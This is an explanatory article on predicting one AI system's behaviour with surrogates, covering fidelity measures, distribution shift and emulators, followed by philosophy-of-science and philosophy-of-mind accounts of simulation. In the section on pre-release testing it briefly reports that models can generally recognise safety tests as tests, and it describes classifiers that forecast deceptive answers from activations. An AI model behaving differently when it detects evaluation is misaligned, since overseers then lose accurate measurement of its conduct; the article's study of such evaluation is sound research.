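# Simulation and Surrogate Prediction of AI System Behaviour

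## Predicting one AI system with another

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text it receives and its weights, billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around it draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore has a probability distribution over responses to a prompt rather than a single answer. For example, when a user asks whether some plan is legal, it might answer "yes" in 70 runs out of 100 and "no" in the other 30.

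Developers, auditors and researchers often want to predict what an AI system will do, and one way is to consult a second system. The system they want to predict is the target, and any other system they use in its place to predict or study its behaviour is a surrogate. Some fields use "surrogate" more narrowly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses it for a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that learns to mimic a complex "teacher". *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025), an engineering paper, uses it for an approximation built from a finite number of input-output pairs. The wider sense also includes models that nobody fitted to the target and that researchers use because they have access to them.

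A separate literature calls language models "simulators" because the text they produce imitates people or fictional characters. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems of this kind, which answer questionnaires in someone's place or imitate a dead relative. The "target" in that work is a human being. Whether a language model imitates people well is a separate question from whether one AI system can stand in for another.

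### Reasons for not running the target

Anyone who has access to the target system, and enough time and money, can run it directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method close to that. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's response, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often undesired behaviour appears. The forecasts of real-world rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by close to tenfold. In the research paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) object that the usual pre-release tests cover too few situations and that models can generally recognise them as tests.

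Running the target is often too expensive, though. This is especially true of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models, and a team tuning an agent repeats the evaluation after each change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen dramatically, while the cost of benchmarking has held steady or risen, probably because people want larger models with longer chains of reasoning. Independent and academic testers can no longer afford much of this benchmarking. *PACE* (2026) predicts a model's scores on four agent benchmarks from its results on a small selection of ordinary test questions. Across 14 models, the mean error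 was under 4%, at less than 1% of the cost of full evaluation. However, it predicts only one score per benchmark, not what the model will do on a given task.

Some purposes require very many runs. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, put 17 instances of a language model on a circle. At each step, every instance read a description of where the others stood and chose to advance, stay or move back. One run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the model. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) runs its billion agents on a surrogate trained to imitate a larger model. Studying rare failures also requires many runs. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million runs have only about a one-in-ten chance of including one. A surrogate that needs less compute makes more runs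 possible, but it helps only if it fails on the same rare inputs as the target. Overall agreement between the two can't confirm this, because such rare failures barely affect it.

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private. Customers send and receive text, at best with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families from its comparison of models because they expose no probabilities to users. Outside researchers who want to examine the internals of such a model have to examine those of another model instead and hope that the findings carry over.

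Running an agent can also do harm, because its tools may reach live systems. OpenAI judged it "potentially dangerous" to replay agents' work with real tools, so it had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the code repository and a record of past tool calls, a discriminator trying to tell simulated runs from real ones performed near chance. The second model replaces the target's environment, but the target itself still runs.

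Finally, the target may not exist yet. A developer choosing training data for a large model wants to predict the result before paying for the training, and usually trains small trial models first. These are unreliable predictors. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that, given the same data source, smaller models give noisier results and occasionally point in the wrong direction.

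### The range of predictors

Surrogates differ in how much they share with the target. Roughly in order, from most to least:

- An exact copy has the target's own weights and performs the same computation.
- A retrained twin has the target's design and training data, but its training began from different random numbers.
- A student is a model, usually a smaller one, that developers train to reproduce the target's outputs.
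- An open substitute is a model that somebody trained for other reasons and that researchers study because the target is closed to them.
- A fitted formula turns a few measured features of the input into a probability for each possible response.
- A reader of explanations is a person or a model that receives an account of how the target behaves and predicts its responses from that account.

Some predictors fit none of these descriptions neatly. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses the target's activations on a prompt, the values its network computes while processing it, to forecast its activations during the answer. A simple classifier then uses the forecast to estimate whether the answer will involve, for example, deception or self-harm. In all four groups of behaviour tested, one version did better than a classifier that used the prompt's activations directly, though some gains were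 small. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden "belief" from some of a model's responses, such as its probability judgements, and uses it to predict decisions that were not used to infer it. This works much less well for less capable models.

Even an exact copy of a model is not a perfect predictor. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet commercial services still return varying answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. Differences in environment also cause errors. OpenAI replayed conversations with a model it had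 already deployed, so the weights were the right ones, and found that imperfect imitation of the real environment accounted for a large part of its forecasting error.

### Fidelity and distribution shift

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Suppose a target refuses 20 of 100 prompts and complies with the other 80, and three surrogates predict which prompts it will refuse.

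| Surrogate | Refusals predicted | Correct refusals | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which attends to the prompt | 20 | 15 | 90 of 100 | 0.69 |
| B, which always predicts compliance | 0 | 0 | 80 of 100 | 0 |
| C, which predicts refusal on the wrong prompts | 20 | 0 | 60 of 100 | −0.25 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Surrogate A and the target each refuse 20% of the time, so independent guessing at those rates would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of prompts. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Surrogate B agrees with the target on 80 prompts while ignoring what they contain. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers. They used a baseline of this kind, which always guessed the most common answer, and counted any result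 that didn't beat it as a failure.

Surrogate C predicts the refusal rate exactly, even though it gets every individual refusal wrong. C is better than B for someone who only wants the rate. In a less extreme case from the billion-agent project, a surrogate with slightly lower accuracy on single exchanges could match the overall share of changed opinions substantially better. Research on language models as stand-ins for human survey respondents has the opposite problem, because it tends to check only averages. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined 52 empirical papers and found that 35 tested only whether the average prediction for each question matched the average human answer.

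Randomness in the target's own responses complicates the count further. When the target that answers "yes" 70% of the time is run alongside an exact copy, both answer "yes" with probability 0.49 and both answer "no" with probability 0.09, so they agree in only 58% of trials. A surrogate that always answers "yes" would agree in 70%. Counting matches between single responses therefore ranks a constant guess above a perfect copy. Comparing the distributions of responses avoids this problem. Ezaki and colleagues use total-variation distance, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. The copy scores 0 and the constant guess scores 0.3.

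Models with the same design and training data can still give different answers if their random seeds differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with the same data and settings but different seeds. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, apart from two outlying runs, but their agreement on individual multiple-choice answers, corrected for chance, settled at a kappa of about 0.5. These models were small, with 14 million to 410 million weights, and larger ones may well agree more closely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the output distributions of larger models converged again faster late in training, while those of the smallest models never did.

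A faithful surrogate reproduces its target's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it can have high fidelity and still be wrong about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that estimate quantities from data. Some surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real quantities worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

The phrase "on a stated set of inputs" matters because a surrogate might match its target on every possible input or only on those that somebody tested. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) distinguishes local surrogates, which need to match the target only near one input, from global ones, which cover the whole domain and may smooth over regions where the target behaves differently. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs on which a surrogate is used differ from those on which it was fitted or tested.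 A fidelity figure from the test inputs may then no longer hold.

Ezaki and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replace their 1,700 calls to the language model with fitted formulas. They fitted one formula for each of three ways of describing the circle to the model, using its responses to artificial arrangements of agents. All three formulas passed tests on artificial arrangements kept out of the fitting. But for two of them, the training data covered the arrangements that interacting agents produce too poorly, and the researchers took those two no further. The third predicted "stay" in some of these arrangements where the language model moved. A revised version did better on average in 44 new runs, though not on every measure. This problem is hard to avoid in any setting with feedback, because each predicted action affects the next input, so one error can lead the surrogate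 into situations missing from its training data.

Users also cause distribution shift when they adapt to a new model and start asking it for different things. OpenAI measured a related effect by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead of its own recent traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### Three questions about a simulation

Saying that one system "simulates" another can mean several things, and it helps to consider them separately. One is that the surrogate predicts the other system well, which fidelity measures for the inputs tested and others like them.

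An exact copy of an AI system predicts it by working the same way. The formulas of Ezaki and colleagues work differently, since they take at most a few dozen numbers as input, while the target reads a text prompt. Other cases are less clear. A language model that correctly predicts a property of its own reply might compute the reply internally and then extract the property from it, a hypothesis that Binder and colleagues call "self-simulation". It might also use a shortcut. Their main experiments test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, but do not establish how it makes the prediction. Philosophers of science disagree about how closely a simulation must resemble its target.

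A company that only needs to predict a target's refusal rate can use any surrogate that has predicted well on similar inputs. An auditor who wants to know why the target refused needs other evidence, because a surrogate can match the target's answers without depending on the same parts of the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages and compared the models in pairs, first on how strongly each favoured "yes", then on how much removing a sentence from the prompt changed that preference. They measured similarity with r², which is 1 when one model's values are an exact linear function of another's and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The median r² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence, so models that gave similar answers often differed in which sentences affected those answers.

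The gap shrank or vanished when the researchers separated questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no". Agreement on the answers fell from 0.72 to 0.50 in one group and 0.41 in the other, while agreement on the effects of missing sentences stayed near 0.43 in both. Much of the original agreement on answers had come from the models getting the same questions right. On factual questions, a surrogate can therefore reach high fidelity largely because it knows the subject, even if it doesn't resemble the target in other ways.

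## What philosophers of science count as a simulation

Philosophers of science developed their definitions of simulation mainly for physical and social systems, such as weather, galaxies and economies. Their usual example of a simulation without a computer is a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, which the Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to study possible engineering works in the bay. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, 2010) describes the model as covering about 1.5 acres, with pumps that imitate the tides and rivers. It reproduces the bay's currents and the boundary between fresh and salt water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, the Corps also used the model to convince voters that one of the possible schemes was dangerous.

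The Bay model uses water to predict how the water in the bay will behave. A computer program that simulates the bay instead uses numbers to represent water levels and salinity, and rules to update them. A neural network trained on the program's results may not contain those rules. Philosophers disagree about which of these count as simulations.

### Imitating a process

In 1991 Paul Humphreys proposed, as a working definition, that a computer simulation is any computer-based method for exploring mathematical models that analytic methods can't solve. An analytic solution is a formula that gives the model's state at any time directly. For example, a stone dropped in a vacuum has fallen gt²/2 metres after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so we can calculate where it is after ten seconds without working through the first nine. Many models of interest have no such formula,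 so a computer starts from an initial state, uses the model's equations to calculate the state a moment later, and repeats this thousands of times.

Hartmann (1996), in *The World as a Process*, objected that scientists also simulate models they could solve on paper, for instance because a moving picture helps them understand the system better than a formula would. Hartmann also objected that Humphreys's definition left out change over time, although scientists, as far as Hartmann could see, use the word "simulation" only for models of changing systems. Hartmann's definition is that a simulation "imitates one process by another process", where a process is any object or system whose state changes in time. More fully, a simulation results when somebody solves the equations of a dynamic model, which is a set of assumptions about a system that includes how it changes.

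The short version of this definition covers the Bay model, in which moving water imitates moving water elsewhere, but the full version excludes it because running the model doesn't involve solving equations. Hartmann calls such cases "experimental simulations" and sets them aside to concentrate on theoretical ones. Humphreys's 1991 definition requires a computer, so it also excludes the Bay model.

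Hartmann also excludes computations that imitate nothing. To estimate π, a program can pick random points in a square and count how many land inside the largest circle that fits in it. The circle covers π/4 of the square, so about 785 of every 1,000 points should land inside. This is a Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to calculate something that need not be random itself. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich argue that such methods lack the purpose of a simulation, because people use them to compute a system's properties and don't study them in place of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a compromise in which the program simulates an imaginary process of dropping objects onto a square. On this view, an astronomer who runs the program to get π for an orbit calculation is simulating falling objects, even though the calculation is about a planet. Other Monte Carlo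 programs do simulate the physical system they are used to study, because that system is itself random.

R. I. G. Hughes objected in 1999 that Hartmann's definition leaves out simulations that imitate a system's structure but not its dynamics. The Ising model, which Hughes discussed, suggests how this can happen. It is an array of sites, each with the value +1 or −1, and physicists use it to study transitions such as that from liquid to vapour. The interaction energies between sites and the array's temperature determine the probability of each arrangement of values. A program might step through thousands of arrangements to estimate those probabilities, but the order in which it visits them need not represent how any system changes over time.

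### Core simulation

In 2004 Humphreys revised his definition to meet both criticisms. A system S provides a "core simulation" of an object or process B if S is a concrete computing device that produces, through a process in time, solutions to a computational model that "correctly represents B, either dynamically or statically". If the model also correctly represents the structure of the real system R to which B belongs, then S provides a core simulation of R with respect to B.

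A program whose model correctly describes the daily rise and fall of salinity at one point in San Francisco Bay simulates that rise and fall. It simulates the bay itself, with respect to salinity, only if the model also correctly describes the bay's structure.

On this definition the target doesn't have to change over time, as in Hughes's cases, but the device has to run, so an algorithm written on paper doesn't simulate anything. The computer's running time need not represent time in the target. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, consider a program that calculates a planet's position at times 1, 2 and 3. Some steps may take the computer longer than others, although they all represent equal intervals. Only the time label attached to each state matters, so nothing would be lost if the computer delivered every state at once.

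The word "correctly" causes more trouble because, read strictly, it implies that a badly mistaken climate model is not a simulation of the climate at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this "unfortunate" and prefers a looser definition, in which a simulation is any system that people believe or hope behaves enough like another for them to learn about the other by studying it. Ramón Alvarado's 2023 definition also allows for bad simulations. He treats computer simulations as technical artefacts built around an abstraction that somebody designed or hypothesised to mimic another system, and an artefact that works badly, such as a slow clock, is still an artefact of its kind.

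The looser wordings fit ordinary usage better, since people talk about bad simulations. But if hoping that something is accurate is enough to make it a simulation, calling it a simulation is no evidence that its predictions are right.

### The equations and the study around them

These definitions mostly concern a program or a single run of it. In the narrowest sense, a computer simulation is a program that works out a model's approximate behaviour step by step. Strictly, it is one implementation, in one programming language on one machine, because changing any of these can alter the results. In 2003, Eric Winsberg described simulation more broadly, as a study that includes choosing a model, putting it into a form that a computer can run, calculating, displaying the output, drawing conclusions about the target and deciding which results to trust. He stressed that simulation results are not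 automatically reliable, and that much of the expertise lies in telling the good ones from the bad.

*A Formal Framework for Computer Simulations* (Durán, 2019) traces two other views of simulation back to the early 1960s. On the first, simulation is a technique for solving equations. A mathematical model represents the target, the computer finds solutions that people can't, and the program represents the target only because the equations do. Two writers in 1966 therefore called simulation "a technique of last resort". On the second view, a simulation describes a system's patterns of behaviour, and the program as a whole represents the system. Durán's example is a simulation of influenza spreading through Italy, which combines census data, a database of airports and direct flights, a model of how people travel and a model of the disease, with no single set of equations underlying the whole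 program.

Durán puts Hartmann and the early Humphreys in the first group and the Humphreys of 2004 in the second, though he admits that the phrase about producing solutions to a model could support the opposite classification. The difference matters when a program produces something that isn't in its equations. One simulation of a satellite under tidal stress showed spikes and a steady downward trend. The trend came from the computer's rounding errors, so the equations could not explain it. Durán concludes that researchers have to explain their results from the program that ran. This is a good reason to study the program as well as the equations, although the equations still described most of the satellite's behaviour.

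Frigg and Reiss argued that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems, in reply to several philosophers who by 2009 were claiming that it called for a new philosophy of science. Studying one thing to learn about another is ordinary scientific practice. For example, researchers experiment on mice to test whether smoking causes cancer, and put model wings in wind tunnels. Solving an equation on a computer also doesn't change what the equation is about. Frigg and Reiss describe a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. The equation of motion has an analytic solution if the hinge is locked, but has to be solved numerically if the hinge swings freely. The symbols for position and momentum mean the same in both cases, so finding an analytic solution for the free hinge wouldn't change how the model relates to the pendulum.

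Frigg and Reiss also separate two questions about reliability. One is whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a matter for mathematics. The other is whether the equations describe the target, which can be asked of any model. Winsberg objects that practitioners often can't answer these separately. They test the model and the calculation together against known facts, and a match may come from two errors that cancel out. Frigg and Reiss concede that this is a real difficulty and that models with analytic solutions don't have it, but see it as a version of the old problem of testing several assumptions at once. Durán thinks their conclusion follows from treating simulation as equation-solving, and that Humphreys, who defended the novelty of simulation, was relying on the other view.

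### What makes a simulation be of its target

A simulation of San Francisco Bay has to be about that bay and not some other stretch of water. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), separate the question of why a model represents its target from the question of whether it does so accurately. In one of their examples, a stunt planner needs to know how fast a car must go to jump across a half-open drawbridge, and treats the car as a sphere moving in a vacuum. If the closed bridge is l metres long and each half is raised to an angle α, the minimum speed is

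v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α ).

For a 60-metre bridge raised to 30 degrees, this gives about 9.5 metres per second. If the planner mismeasures the angle as 15 degrees, the result is about 6.3 metres per second, and the car falls into the river. The mistaken model is still a model of that bridge, because otherwise it couldn't misrepresent it.

One family of accounts explains representation by resemblance. Some philosophers require an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between the parts of two structures that preserves the relations among them. A physical bay has no built-in mathematical structure, so on this view the model has to match a mathematical description of data about the bay. Others require only similarity between the model and the thing itself. Nelson Goodman objected that anything is similar to anything else in some respect, so somebody has to specify which respects count and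 how close the likeness must be. Philosophers of mind, including Justin Fisher, have tried to specify this for mental simulation, in which one person predicts another by running a similar mental process. Similarity also runs in both directions, while representation usually doesn't. The bay resembles the Bay model as much as the model resembles the bay, but the bay doesn't represent the model.

Inferential accounts explain representation by how people use models. In Mauricio Suárez's version, a model represents a target if its users direct it at that target and if it allows competent, informed users to draw specific conclusions about the target. This covers both the sphere in a vacuum and the Bay model, and a model can still represent its target when the conclusions are false. The account's weakness is that it doesn't explain which features of the model make those conclusions possible.

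Nguyen and Frigg reject both approaches in favour of an account they call DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. For example, a shipbuilder might tow a scale model through a tank to find out how powerful an engine a liner needs. The model denotes the liner, meaning that the shipbuilder uses it to stand for that ship. In the tank it exemplifies, or displays, a certain resistance at a certain speed. The shipbuilder uses a key to convert these into figures for the full-sized ship, then imputes those figures to the ship, rightly or wrongly.

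The key rarely consists of multiplying everything by the same number. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship must travel at one fifth of the ship's speed to make a comparable pattern of waves, because the required speed scales with the square root of length. Friction scales differently and needs its own correction. A change of scale can even remove the behaviour of interest. The philosopher Max Black pointed out that a model of a uranium bomb won't explode if it is too small.

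An advantage of DEKI is that a model can represent something it barely resembles, provided there is a key that its users know. A computer's numbers can stand for salinity in this way, but having a key doesn't make the resulting claims true.

### Learned emulators

Many engineering simulations take too long to run as often as their users would like, so the users run them a limited number of times and fit a faster statistical model to the results. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) defines such a surrogate as an emulator, built from data, that approximates how a simulation's outputs depend on its inputs. Engineers use emulators to try out many designs quickly. The main drawback, according to Palar and colleagues, is that an emulator obscures how the inputs physically produce the outputs.

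A fluid simulation of San Francisco Bay might take a day to run. Engineers could run it 500 times with different tides and river flows, record the final salinity at one point, and train a neural network to predict that salinity from the settings. This network is a direct emulator, which goes from settings to result in one calculation. A stepwise emulator takes the state of the whole bay at one moment, predicts the state an hour later, and uses its own prediction as the next input. Neither network contains an equation for the motion of water. The formulas that Ezaki and colleagues fitted to a language model were also stepwise.

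Humphreys's 1991 definition covers both, because each is a computer-based method for finding out what otherwise unsolvable equations imply. The narrow sense requires step-by-step calculation, so it excludes the direct emulator.

Hartmann's definition also excludes the direct emulator. Its neural network calculates in stages, but none of them corresponds to the bay at an intermediate time. Like the random points in the square, it is a way to compute a result, although engineers do study it in place of the original. The stepwise emulator imitates the bay's successive states, so it satisfies the short version of Hartmann's definition. It is less clear whether it solves the equations of a dynamic model. Hartmann accepts simulations made of simple rules for updating cells on a grid, so differential equations aren't essential. But a scientist chooses such rules as assumptions about the target,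 whereas training produced the network's rule, and perhaps nobody can state it.

Under Humphreys's 2004 definition, the emulator can simulate the bay's salinity without simulating the bay. When it runs, its computational model is the network, not the fluid equations. If the network represents the salinity correctly, it satisfies the first clause, and the computer running it provides a core simulation of the salinity. The second clause requires the model to represent the structure of the bay, but the network may contain nothing that corresponds to a channel or a current. Because the representation has to be correct, the emulator may not even simulate the salinity for river flows far outside its training data.

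The definitions based on belief or hope are easier to satisfy. The stepwise emulator qualifies if engineers hope that it behaves enough like the bay to teach them something. Alvarado's version probably includes the direct emulator as well, because its makers designed it to mimic another system. In Winsberg's broad sense, a study could be a simulation if it builds one of these networks, checks it against fresh runs and uses it to draw conclusions about the bay, but neither network is a simulation by itself. Durán's two views also differ on emulators. People who see simulation as solving equations expect the program to implement those equations with few changes, and an emulator doesn't implement them at all. Those who see it as describing behaviour can accept an emulator as one component among many.

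The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) treats simulation and machine learning as distinct methods. Simulations usually start from established theory and known causes, while machine learning is often used where the causes are unknown. An emulator trained on a physical simulation fits neither description well, because its training data come from a theory that the network doesn't contain.

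Ordinary simulations also contain parts that don't describe any mechanism. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are too large to show individual clouds, so a fitted relation may link the average humidity in a box to its average cloud cover. Suzanne Kawamleh has examined proposals to use neural networks for this, and doubts that they will be as reliable as models based on physical principles. People still call a climate model a simulation when some of its relations are fitted. In a pure emulator, all of them are fitted, so the absence of equations is partly a matter of degree.

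Frigg and Reiss separated two questions, which here are whether the equations describe the bay and whether the computer solved them accurately. Engineers who use an emulator also have to ask whether it matches the original program. Suppose the program puts the salinity two units too high, and the emulator's figure is two units below the program's. The emulator then agrees with measurements only because the two errors cancel, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel under new conditions. Engineers would discover this by checking the emulator against the program, but not by checking it only against the bay.

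The engineers also can't do some of their earlier experiments with the direct emulator. They can put a barrier across the Bay model, or redraw the coastline in the fluid program, and watch what the water does. The direct emulator takes only tides and river flows as inputs, so they can't add a barrier to it. Someone would have to run the original program with barriers and retrain the network.

### Reliable data from a model unlike its target

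A model can produce good data without working like the system the data describe. Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023), in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, argue that philosophers have focused too exclusively on whether the model mimics its target, when sometimes the data it produces mimic the target instead.

Their main example comes from research on voting rules. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman wanted to know how often different rules lead to paradoxical results, such as a small change in the electorate producing an odd change of winner. Many of these paradoxes are so rare that studying them takes millions of elections, and data existed for only a few thousand. Plassmann and Tideman therefore built a Monte Carlo model and adjusted its parameters until the simulated elections were statistically similar to the real ones. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,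 which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The simulated elections had to match the real ones in, for example, how often one candidate wins clearly, how often two or three are in close contention, and how often a candidate whom few voters rank first is the second choice of many.

The model doesn't work like an electorate. It generates votes at random and ignores strategic voting, in which people misstate their preferences to get a better result. Some of its parameters have no known counterpart in a real election. Lehtinen and Raerinne nevertheless count its output as simulated data because it mimics records of real votes. They relax the usual definition so that the data must mimic something but the model need not. By that standard even a direct emulator could qualify, although it mimics the output of another program instead.

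They accept that a model's workings sometimes matter. Climate researchers use physical simulations to fill gaps in weather records, and these simulations have to mimic the climate because the records themselves need correcting. In other cases a deliberate inaccuracy is useful. When critics of climate models reported a mismatch between predicted temperatures and satellite measurements, Benjamin Santer and colleagues generated artificial data with no such mismatch built in. The critics' statistical test found one anyway, which showed that the test was faulty. Santer's model had to be realistic in some respects, such as how strongly one period's temperature depends on the last, but it had to leave out the disputed mismatch, whether or not that mismatch was real.

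The voting data are likewise reliable for a particular purpose. They support comparisons between voting rules applied to rankings like those in the real records. They are a poor guide to what would happen if a country adopted a new rule and its voters responded by voting strategically, because the model has no voters who could respond.

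## How closely a simulator must resemble its target

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about how people predict one another. If Steve wants a banana, and believes there are none at home but some at the local grocer's, most people can guess where he is going when he leaves the house. According to the theory-theory, they work this out from stored knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Hardly anyone can state this knowledge, so defenders of the theory-theory compare it to grammar. English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule it breaks, and people may know a theory of minds in the same tacit way.

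The rival view is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in separate papers in 1986 and Alvin Goldman took up soon afterwards. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) is a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's position and goals, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Her decision-making runs offline, meaning that it doesn't cause her to act as it normally would. She doesn't need a theory of how chess players decide, because she uses her own mind as an "analog model" of the opponent's, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* puts it.

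One AI system could also predict another either by using stored facts about the target, which is information-based prediction, or by running a process like the target's. The debate about how people predict each other is useful here because it produced several exact definitions of simulation, along with counterexamples to most of them.

### The suspension bridge

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is only another form of theorising. Suppose someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks herself what she will do when the wind blows. Her answer will depend on how much she knows about the physics of bridges. When she imagines being another person, she may likewise be drawing on what she knows about people, in which case her prediction comes from that theory and the pretence adds nothing.

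Goldman replied in 1989 by distinguishing theory-driven simulation from process-driven simulation. Pretending to be a bridge is theory-driven, because people have no internal process like a bridge's and must rely on knowledge for every step. A process-driven simulation needs no such knowledge if it meets two conditions, which *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes from Goldman. Its process and its starting state must both be the same as the target's, or relevantly similar. The simulation will then end in a state that matches the target's, even if the person running it does not know how the process works. People can simulate other people in this way because they have decision-making processes of their own.

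An experiment with coffee mugs shows why the starting state matters. People who own a mug ask more for it than other people think it is worth. When researchers asked people without a mug to predict what they would sell one for if they were given it, the predictions were too low. Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alan Leslie took this as evidence against simulation theory. They argued that people predicting their own behaviour have exactly the right decision-making process, and that the situation seemed too simple to imagine wrongly, so a simulation should have got the price right. Goldman answers in *Simulation Theory* (2005) that people do imagine it wrongly, because their current situation limits how well they can imagine a different one. If so, the right process gave the wrong answer because it started from the wrong state. A copy of an AI model would fail for the same reason if its prompt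 left out something in the target's prompt.

Goldman later distinguished two senses of "simulation", which Herschbach (2008) illustrates in *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control*. A scale model of the solar system simulates by replication, since its parts move round one another as the planets do. A weather program simulates by computational modelling, since it correctly describes the weather's successive states without going through those states itself. Simulation theorists mean replication, and Goldman treats the theory-theory as a claim that people use computational modelling. Philosophers of mind therefore class computational modelling as theorising, although philosophers of science regard it as typical simulation.

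### Resemblance and reuse

Goldman's conditions require a "relevantly similar" process but do not specify which similarities are relevant. The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the resulting mental states instead. One state simulates another if it resembles it in some significant respects, such as what it is about, what it leads to, how it feels or which parts of the brain produce it. For example, if Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and Omar visualises one, Omar's mental image simulates Lisa's experience because it resembles it.

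But resemblance is symmetric. Lisa's experience also resembles Omar's image, so by this definition she is simulating him, which is clearly wrong. The same problem arose for the Bay model, because the bay resembles the model but doesn't represent it. Goldman's solution in 2006 was to require that the simulating state fulfil one of its own functions by resembling the other state. Mental images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but visual experiences don't have the function of resembling images.

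Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that Goldman's definition still fails to separate simulation from theorising. The Stanford entry illustrates her point with Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who has detailed knowledge of how vision works and extremely powerful reasoning. She uses both to work out an image of a yellow banana. The image resembles Lisa's experience and fulfils its function, so it counts as a simulation under the definition, even though Rosanna produced it exactly as the theory-theory describes.

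Hurley proposed that one state simulates another when the same type of mechanism produces both, but the target state comes from the mechanism's primary function and the simulating state comes from a different use of it. For example, Lisa uses her visual mechanism to see, and Omar reuses his to visualise, so his state simulates hers. Rosanna's image does not simulate Lisa's state because it comes from her reasoning mechanism.

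The psychologist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an ability: the task, the algorithm that performs it, and the physical structure that carries out the algorithm. The Stanford entry uses "process" for the task or the algorithm and "mechanism" for the physical structure. A brain and a computer can both work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, so they can share a process but have different mechanisms. Hurley's definition requires the simulator to resemble its target at the physical level.

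Goldman replied with another case, in which Omar visualises the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana. Omar is reusing his visual mechanism, so by Hurley's definition his image of the bridge simulates Lisa's experience of the banana. Because that is absurd, Goldman concluded that resemblance is the central feature of simulation after all.

The obvious remedy is to require both. On the combined definition, which the Stanford entry adopts, a state M* simulates a state M if:

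- both are mental states;
- M* resembles M in significant respects;
- M comes from a process that uses a mechanism of some type for its primary function;
- M* comes from a process that reuses a mechanism of that same type.

The table gives the verdict of each definition on the four cases.

| Does this count as a simulation? | Resemblance alone | Resemblance with a function | Reuse alone | Combined |
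|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's image, of Lisa's experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lisa's experience, of Omar's image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rosanna's image, of Lisa's experience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Omar's image of the bridge, of Lisa's experience | No | No | Yes | No |

Simulation theorists support the two halves of the combined definition, reuse and resemblance, with different evidence. They argue for reuse by pointing out that visualising activates some of the brain areas involved in sight, and that patients with left neglect, who have no perceptual experience of the left half of space, also fail to imagine the left half of a scene. As evidence of resemblance, they cite findings that people's eyes move in roughly the same way when they visualise something as when they see it, and that some patients mistake their mental images for perceptions.

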